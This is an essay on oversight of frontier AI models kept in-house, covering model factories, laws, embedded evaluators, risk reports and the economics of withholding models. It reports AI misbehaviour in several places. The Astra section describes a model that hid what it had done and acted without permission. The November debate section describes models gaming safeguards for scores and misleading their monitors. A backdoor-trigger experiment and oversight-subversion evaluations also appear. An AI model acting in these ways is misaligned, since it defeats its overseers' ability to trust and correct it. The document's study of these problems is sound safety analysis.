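The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the Department of Energy more access than either state has. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. But the bill's main enforcement tool is a ban on deploying models that don't comply. The bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban has no effect on a teacher model that the company never meant to deploy.

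### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper find three weaknesses in how these laws treat internal use, and each looks different for a company that sells students.

They call one *scope ambiguity*. For example, SB 53 and RAISE require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. A company could describe months of heavy use as research. That would be hard to claim if the model were a teacher used to fill thousands of paid orders a year, and the EU's exemption for systems built solely for scientific research wouldn't fit either. So a company that uses its best model to produce narrow models for customers is easier to classify than one whose best model only helps its own researchers, although a company might do both with the same teacher.

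Another weakness is that the rules assume a fairly stable product. Customers want a public model to behave predictably, so its developer updates it in distinct versions. An in-house model can change every day through further training and new tools. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and modifies throughout February. By March it may have quite different abilities, but no single change was large enough, by the company's own definition, to require a new report. The quarterly summary comes later and doesn't have to include the test results behind it.

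Selling students would give regulators a practical way to deal with this. For each delivery, the company could record the date, which version of the teacher made the student, what tools the teacher had and when the company last tested it. A factory with a thousand orders a year would produce about three of these records a day. None of the laws in the table specifically requires these records, but a company will need most of the information anyway to trace a faulty student back to its teacher.

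The hardest problem is that regulators don't know what to ask for. The federal bill would let officials demand a model's weights, but they would first have to know that the company had such a model. RAISE partly solves this by making large developers register with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The register identifies the companies but doesn't describe their internal models. SB 53 has no register, but unlike RAISE, it protects employees who report dangers.

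A company that advertises students trained by a powerful teacher reveals that the teacher exists, but the students are weak evidence of what it can do. A student that is excellent at billing might come from the company's best model or from one three years older, especially since the most capable model isn't always the best teacher for a task.

Kwon and Casper suggest penalties that include barring a company from external deployment until it shows that its internal models comply. This would work unusually well on a company that keeps its general model in-house, because its whole business is selling the narrow models trained from it. A regulator could stop new deliveries while leaving the general model running, and expect the company to cooperate quickly, though someone would first have to discover the violation.

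### Evaluators inside the company

One way to discover violations is to have outsiders work inside the company. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings without approval, though Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built.

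METR has the highest of three levels of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish. If Anthropic removes something from one of METR's reports, METR can disclose the removal and say whether it agrees.

Anthropic compares this to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. Kwon and Casper mention nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives. But those inspectors have legal authority, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR takes no payment, which helps its independence, but AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

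OpenAI's version began a month later and is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will look for signs that a model tries to subvert its own training or oversight, or that of its successors, and check whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that Apollo can examine some unreleased OpenAI models and METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

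Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any real conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise.

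Omitting Slack from evaluators' access matters because staff at OpenAI noticed forbidden activity weeks before the Hugging Face attack without stopping it. An evaluator limited to models and test results would probably have missed this, but reading the staff's messages might have led them to ask why the staff didn't stop it.

Both programmes have started. They are voluntary, as is the White House Accord, in which six companies agreed to outside evaluation. For a company that sells only students, such evaluators would be the main source of independent evidence about the teacher. They could check its permissions, read a sample of its requests and confirm that nobody was using it for work outside the factory.

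### Risk reports and audits

A company can also publish its own account of a model's risks. Anthropic did this in August 2026 and let METR read a longer, private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In public, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its best estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure might plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

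The public statement was accurate, but a reader would probably imagine a number well below 1.97. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR had been harsher about the February report, which in its view did not adequately support its conclusion.

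Outside reviewers can therefore correct a company's account, but they may be unable to show why. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to speed up too. This concern is reasonable, and it would apply to almost anything a company could reveal about an unreleased teacher model. With a public model, readers can at least run some tests themselves.

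*Internal audit* is a more ordinary remedy, and most large public companies already have it. The auditors are usually employees, but they report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three levels: the model's behaviour, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and the way the company makes decisions. Findings about the model go out of date fastest and require the scarcest skills to produce. Findings about the surrounding systems last longer, and ordinary security auditors can do much of the work.

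This suits a model factory, whose safety would depend largely on mundane facts about its systems. An auditor could try to read one order's letters from within another order, measure how much data can leave the teacher's machines, and see what happens when an employee requests a student that finds software flaws. But annual audits would be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so the teacher could be three versions newer by the next audit.

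The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management works, but lets them decide whether that means an audit department. In late 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks covered how these companies govern themselves, rather than just particular models and security certificates. An internal audit informs only the board, so the public and regulators would not learn its findings unless the company shared them.

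### One number for an unreleased model

In November 2026 OpenAI tried a different kind of disclosure. In a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of its models since GPT-3.5. This is the same cross-entropy loss that Busbridge and colleagues studied, averaged over the tokens of a test text and measured before the company trains the model for particular uses. Pachocki calls it log-perplexity. Assuming natural logarithms, e^(−loss) is the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token (strictly, the geometric mean). The test text is OpenAI's own internal code:

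| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects new "transformative" abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

A small change in the number can come with a large change in ability, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which point. Pachocki wants developers across the industry to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they can monitor their models better. The limit would also cover models that are still in-house.

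Mowshowitz acknowledges the measure's weaknesses. The loss doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, and companies use different test texts. He points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He also mentions a concern that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have affected the older scores. Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base. This figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used OpenAI's test text and the same tokens, which most developers could not do.

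The measure suits a company that sells only students, because the company can disclose something about its teacher without giving anyone access to it. OpenAI's graph, for example, included an unreleased internal model. The public would see that the teacher had improved, and roughly when. But outsiders can't verify a score on private code, and later training could improve the teacher enormously without changing the score. A regulator could solve the verification problem by keeping a text secret and testing the teacher on it inside the company. Publication and the evaluator programmes have both begun, but no law in the table requires either.

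### Small copies for researchers

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring any company that releases a frontier model to also release a small "analog" that researchers can examine. The analog would be trained on the same data and distilled from the large model, with between 0.5% and 5% of its parameters, and anyone could download it. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000 in total. The company would have one to three months after the main release to publish the analog.

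The idea depends on safety methods developed on the small model also working on the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite encouraging experiments. In one, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in several models, and found a change to a small model's internal activity that suppressed it. When they applied the change to larger models, the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. But the small model had 0.5 billion parameters and the larger ones had 1.5 billion and 3 billion, at most six times as many. An analog under this proposal would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the model it stands for. The experiments don't show that the methods would transfer across so large a difference in size, or that an analog would share a dangerous ability that appears only in the large model.

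The proposal as written wouldn't apply to the teacher, because the duty begins when the large model is released. A government could instead apply the duty to models used heavily in-house. The company would then have to publish an analog, a small general model distilled from its teacher, which is the kind of model it chose not to sell. If the teacher had a trillion parameters, the analog could have as many as 50 billion, more than the 32-billion-parameter student that kept most of DeepSeek-R1's ability in mathematics. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest a security check before release, but it would be safer to give only approved researchers access to the analog, on the company's own machines. No law in the table requires analogs.

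### Whether a wider gap is safer

All these remedies are meant to inform outsiders about a model they can't use. People also disagree about whether developers should keep such a model to themselves at all.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) suggests that the time between a model's first internal use and its release could serve as an "adaptation buffer", in which security companies could use the new model to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally capable one. But the article also describes policymakers as "flying blind", and calls for the government to require more information about companies' most capable internal systems and to test models earlier in their development.

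*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the AI Futures notes blog, is more critical. It argues that the decisive moment is when a company lets a model automate its AI research, because that model will shape the aims of its successors. Keeping the model from the public doesn't make that moment safer, but it does mean that fewer people understand what is coming and that more power stays with the few who have access. The post tentatively advises companies not to delay release unless they also slow development and internal use.

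The post's author accepts that delaying a model's release probably reduces misuse in the short term, for example when the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The author also accepts that a public model helps rivals, who can use it for their own research or distil it. But the author expects the balance to shift against delay over several years, because defenders would have had less practice and a sudden release after a long delay could catch everyone unprepared. The author's example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had been using internally for four months at the time, and which the author considers too weak to pose a serious risk of global catastrophe. The author acknowledges that these are one person's judgements, and the post includes no measurements of how much the public learns from a release.

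A company that sells only students would create a permanent gap instead of a delay. The buffer that AI Frontiers describes is useful only if defenders can use the strong model, and this company would not let them. It could offer them students instead, such as the bank's model for repairing software. Those would cover the weaknesses somebody thought to order a student for, but defenders couldn't explore unfamiliar ones themselves. They would also have no release date to prepare for. If a competitor started selling an equally capable model, the public would get several years of progress at once.

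The post's strongest objection applies only to withheld models that build their successors. If the company used its teacher only to fill customers' orders, and never for its own AI research, the teacher would have much less influence on its successors. Outsiders would have good reason to doubt a promise to keep to this, because using the teacher for research would be very profitable and almost impossible for them to detect. Someone independent would need a legal right to be on site and see, week after week, what the teacher was being used for.

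## Commercial pressure to release the general model

Several developers have kept a large model in-house while selling smaller ones. This differs from the proposal because the smaller models were also general, and the developers usually held back the large model for reasons other than fear of what the public would do with it.

### Large models that stayed in-house

In April 2025 Meta described Llama 4 Behemoth, a teacher model with nearly 2 trillion parameters that was still in training, and said it had distilled a smaller model, Llama 4 Maverick, from it. Meta released Maverick's weights for anyone to download. Maverick was itself a general model that could chat, write code and interpret images. Meta also planned to release Behemoth, but The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. This suggests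 that Meta held Behemoth back because its performance was disappointing.

The case of Claude 3.5 Opus is less clear. Anthropic promised the model for late 2024, then removed the date from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites a claim by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, that Anthropic had finished the model and kept it in-house to write synthetic data and judge outputs. According to SemiAnalysis, this greatly improved the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Keeping the larger model in-house would have made economic sense, because Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous large model and $15 for Sonnet. If Sonnet could acquire most of the larger model's ability, few customers would pay for the larger one.

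Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, writing that no larger or more expensive model had played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month later, The Decoder's *Anthropic prepares new Claude hybrid LLMs with reasoning capability* described the large model as indefinitely delayed. People still cite the large model as an example of a withheld teacher, although Amodei has contradicted the report on which the example rests.

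Understanding AI also doubted that Anthropic would have kept a dramatically better model unreleased, whatever it used the model for. OpenAI had just started charging $200 a month for its best model, so some customers would evidently pay a lot for the extra ability. A company that keeps its teacher model in-house would have to give up that revenue.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, for safety reasons. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026), the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without the user's permission. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal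 article, says OpenAI expected to use the model's base for more reinforcement learning and for new models in the GPT-6 series. That means training the same weights further rather than distilling them into a student model.

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, its customers hardly had to wait for another general model. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and had added two more general models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving 6.1. The decision shows that a developer will give up a planned release when a model behaves badly, but it is much weaker evidence that a developer would stop releasing general models.

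Anthropic's "Model 2" looks more like a teacher model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses it heavily in-house for coding, agentic work and generating data, and has no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it never intends to sell. It has not said which models, if any, it trains on Model 2's data. Meanwhile, it sells general Claude models in four sizes.

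### When a student pays for itself

A student is cheap to run but costs money to make, so it pays only if the customer uses it enough. Suppose the billing-code order costs $50,000 to set up. A competitor's general model would code each letter for 2 cents, and the student does it for a tenth of a cent. (All these prices are invented.) The hospital group breaks even after this many letters:

> set-up cost / (general model's cost per letter − student's cost per letter) = 50,000 / (0.02 − 0.001) ≈ 2.6 million

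A hospital group with 500,000 letters a year would need more than five years to break even, while a software company that codes 50 million letters a year for many hospitals would need less than three weeks. If the hospital group also paid $5,000 a year to retrain the student on new codes, it would lose more than half its annual saving and take 11 years to break even.

Mistakes matter even more than volume. If a wrong code costs $10 to find and correct, a student that makes two more mistakes per hundred letters than the general model adds 20 cents to the cost of each letter, about ten times what it saves. At these prices, the student saves money overall only if its error rate is no more than 0.19 percentage points above the general model's. Students can nearly match their teachers at simple classification, but 0.19 points is a very small margin.

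The calculation also assumes that prices stay the same, although developers keep making their models cheaper. Suppose the price of the general model halves every year and the student's running cost doesn't change:

| Year | General model, per letter | Student, per letter | Saving on 500,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cents | 0.1 cents | $9,500 |
| 2 | 1 cent | 0.1 cents | $4,500 |
| 3 | 0.5 cents | 0.1 cents | $2,000 |
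| 4 | 0.25 cents | 0.1 cents | $750 |
| 5 | 0.125 cents | 0.1 cents | $125 |

The savings add up to less than $17,000 before the general model becomes cheaper than the student in the sixth year, so the hospital group never gets its $50,000 back. In practice the student would probably get cheaper to run too, since both models use the same kinds of chip. But if both costs halve every year, the savings total less than $19,000, however long the hospital group keeps the student.

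A model factory could change this by lowering the set-up cost. At 2 cents a letter, having the teacher label 15,000 letters costs about $300, so most of the $50,000 would pay people to write the specification, inspect the data and test the result. If scripts cut the total to $5,000, the hospital group would break even in a little over six months at today's prices.

Even then, many tasks are too rare to justify an order. Suppose a large hospital group has 1,000 different tasks for AI and makes 30 million requests a year. The most common task accounts for about 4 million requests, the second for half that number, the third for a third of it, and so on. Billing would come eighth, with 500,000. If every task had the costs in the original example and prices stayed the same, only the four most common tasks would repay a $50,000 set-up within three years, and they would cover 28% of the requests.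 With a $5,000 set-up, 45 tasks would repay it, covering 59% of the requests. The hospital group would still want a general model for the other 955 tasks.

### Why customers pay for generality

Those 955 tasks include many that nobody at the hospital group has thought of yet. A manager who wonders whether AI could summarise complaints or translate a leaflet can find out in a few minutes with a general model, but with students the manager has to write a specification and pay for an order first.

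A general model also needs only one contract, one security review and one connection to the hospital group's software. A customer with 45 narrow models would have to test and update each of them, and staff would have to send each document to the right one. Generality is even more valuable for agents, because nobody can list in advance all the steps of a job like contesting an insurance claim.

Anthropic's sales show how much customers will pay for general AI models. Its revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, which summarises the company's filing for its public share sale. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 the year before. Most of them pay by use, which Anthropic calls a "pay-for-intelligence" model. Usage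 fees made up about $3.8 billion of the company's $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

Existing customers were also spending more. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that for every $100 a group of customers had spent on Claude a year earlier, the same group was now spending about $900, even counting those who had left. This could mean that customers kept finding new uses for a general model, or that they were doing much more of the same thing. The prospectus mentions coding, research and analysis but doesn't break down the revenue between them. If most of it came from coding, a company with an excellent coding student model might win a good share, although such a model would hardly be narrow.

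Sales of student models would have to replace this revenue. At $50,000 an order, a company would need about 326,000 orders in six months, or 1,800 a day, to match Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. It could expect little further revenue from a customer who held the weights, because the running cost of a tenth of a cent per letter would go toward the customer's own computers. However, the company would save the cost of running a general model for millions of people. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue in that half-year on computing and infrastructure, both to serve customers and to develop new models.

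The best-known case for the other side comes from NVIDIA, whose chips run both large and small models. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues argue that most of what agents do is repetitive. An agent may call a language model hundreds of times during a job, but many of those calls only turn a sentence into a database query or fill in a form. By their estimate, serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion, and small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls made by the three open-source agents they examined.

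These are estimates, and nobody replaced the calls to see whether the agents still worked. Even by these estimates, 30% to 60% of the calls would still need a larger model. The method that Belcak and colleagues recommend is also awkward for a company that withholds its general model, because customers have to use a general model first to find out which small models they need. A customer runs an agent on the general model, records the calls, groups similar ones and fine-tunes a small model for each group.

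Cost could still push customers towards student models. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that some organisations have already cut back because paying by use became expensive. But a customer that wants to save money can buy students for its common tasks and keep a general model for the rest. That helps distillation services but not a company that refuses to sell its general model.

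### What one company loses by holding back

If one company stops selling its general model while its competitors continue, customers can switch, and Anthropic's third quarter suggests how quickly they might. Its revenue was $16.8 billion, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts growth from the previous quarter at 45%, which is slow by Anthropic's standards. He attributes the slower growth partly to customers' dislike of several of its models and to strong competition from GPT-6 Astra, while others attribute it to seasonal effects. If customers respond this much to a slightly less useful model, they would presumably respond far more to a company that offered no general model.

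The company would also have fixed costs to cover. Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, and much of it is due whether or not customers use the computers, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out that fixed costs are dangerous when revenue depends on usage. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, enough for roughly two and a half years of average payments under those agreements. A company in that position could stop selling its general model for a while, but it would have less to spend on the next general model, and the narrow models trained from it might then fall behind a competitor's.

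Keeping the teacher safe in-house also costs money. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, and that tighter security has caused expensive delays. The delays would harm a factory more than the 20%, which would add very little to its costs because writing data for an order takes so little of the teacher's time.

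A simple example shows why a company that cares about misuse might still sell. Suppose two companies each earn $50 billion a year by selling competing general models. If both sold only students, each would earn $30 billion. If only one held back, it would earn $10 billion and its competitor $95 billion. Suppose too that each company values the reduction in misuse as highly as $25 billion when both hold back, and $5 billion when only one does. The table adds the two amounts, in billions of dollars, for one of the companies:

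| | Competitor sells only students | Competitor sells its general model |
|---|---|---|
| Company sells only students | 55 | 15 |
| Company sells its general model | 100 | 50 |

Whatever the competitor does, the company is better off selling. But both companies would be better off if they both held back, which is worth 55 to each, than if they both sold, which is worth 50. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. If each company valued the reduction in misuse at less than $20 billion, there would be no dilemma, because both would rather sell and neither would want an agreement.

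Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company sees itself as under competitive pressure. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators in without waiting for other companies to do the same, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. It also expects to lose to competitors if it doesn't use its models to build better ones.

As Stix and colleagues expected, a model that can do AI research may be worth more to the company in-house than on sale. Investors might accept years of low sales for it. The company could then afford to withhold the general model, but it would be using the model for in-house AI research, which *Beware delaying public deployment* raises concerns about.

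### How long the benefit would last

A company that keeps its general model in-house starts losing customers immediately, while the benefit to everyone else lasts only until someone releases a similar model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Logan Graham, who leads the team that looks for its models' most dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would release comparable models in 6 to 18 months.

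A competitor can keep safeguards on a model it hosts, but not on one that people download. The important date for someone planning a cyberattack is therefore when a capable open model arrives. DeepSeek claimed in April that its open models were three to six months behind the leading models.

If that is right and the gap stays the same, a company that never sold a general model again would keep the models available to the public about six months behind its teacher model. It would bear the full commercial cost every year to maintain that delay, and defenders couldn't use the teacher to prepare in the meantime.

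Withholding general models might also slow the progress of open models if much of that progress comes from copying, though Toner doubts that it does. If only one company withheld its model, it would make little difference, because copiers have switched to other models before. But they would have much less to copy if all the leading developers did the same.

Governments could restrict open models, but many people would object. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, says that losing Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". Supporters also value open models because they let businesses avoid depending on one supplier. The hospital group, for example, could fine-tune one on its own coded letters, so a company selling students also has to offer something better than that.

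### What an agreement would change

If no developer sold a general model and no good open one existed, the alternative to a student would be clerks. Suppose a clerk's time costs $2 a letter. A $50,000 order would then pay for itself after about 25,000 letters, which the hospital group would reach in less than three weeks. In the example with 1,000 tasks, a student would pay for itself within three years on 480 of them, which account for 90% of the requests. The company could also charge far more than $50,000 for popular orders. But some of those tasks would be too difficult for a student, and clerks would still have to check the work.

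Selling only narrow models could be a decent business if every company did it, but it is a poor one for a company acting alone. Customers would pay for the difference, and the remaining 520 tasks would stay with human staff.

An agreement not to sell general models would be easier to check than a limit on training, because anyone can see whether a company is selling a general model, but only insiders can see what it is training. The companies would have to agree on what counts as narrow, though. A "coding student" with 32 billion parameters might answer questions on almost anything. Tests of off-task capability could help draw the line, but developers would have a strong incentive to pass them. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder, similarly warns that AI companies could try to game the benchmarks that regulators rely on.

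Competition law may be another obstacle, since competitors who agree not to sell something can look like a cartel. A government would probably have to require or approve the arrangement. In the same article, investors and executives ask for clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions about who gets access to a model. Developers in other countries would also have to take part, or customers would buy from them.

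There was little coordination of this kind in 2026. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra and paused some of its training, while Anthropic said it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. In November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree to limit how capable a model they train, but a company that stayed below the limit could still sell everything it made.

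### The debate of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. According to Daily Sabah's summary, some of them thought the companies could fix the problems with their unreleased models, while others wanted all training of new models to stop.

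The employees worried mainly about controlling the models. They described some that had learned to get round safeguards for a higher score, and others that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees also feared that their executives would put profit first. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports their complaint that executives had become "out of touch with the severity of safety risks". The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't tell how many of their colleagues agree.

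Neither company announced that it would stop releasing frontier models. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It also said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol only a week before the article appeared.

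Anthropic's reply is a fair objection to treating internal use as a complete solution, and the incidents of July support it. But release could still add to the danger, because a model that is hard to control inside one company could be harder to control in thousands of others. A company that only wanted to keep selling could also give the same reply.

According to Business Today, one option under discussion was to limit access to particular applications in business, science and mathematics, without giving the public a model's full capabilities. This resembles the proposal to sell only narrow models, except that the applications could still run on the general model. A mathematics application, for example, could send each user's question to the general model and return only a proof. A jailbreak could then still bring out the general model's other abilities.

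Limited applications would be easier to sell, however. Customers would get the strongest model's ability in their field, including at long tasks that student models may not manage, and the company could charge for every use. It would also avoid the cost of making and testing a student model. OpenAI and Anthropic already release some models to small groups of partners first. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, as The Information reported, and Anthropic did it with Mythos Preview.

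A company can also share a withheld model's results without giving anyone access to the model. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and Exame reports that the communities behind the Lean proof-checking software said they had verified it. People can accept a software-checked proof without trusting the model that produced it. But few other model outputs are so easy to check, and a published proof brings in no usage fees.

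Anthropic now has public shareholders who may object if it gives up revenue. Its shares fell below their original price in early trading on the day the Axios article appeared, though the article may not have been the cause. But the founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on key matters, so they could withhold a model even if most other investors disagreed.
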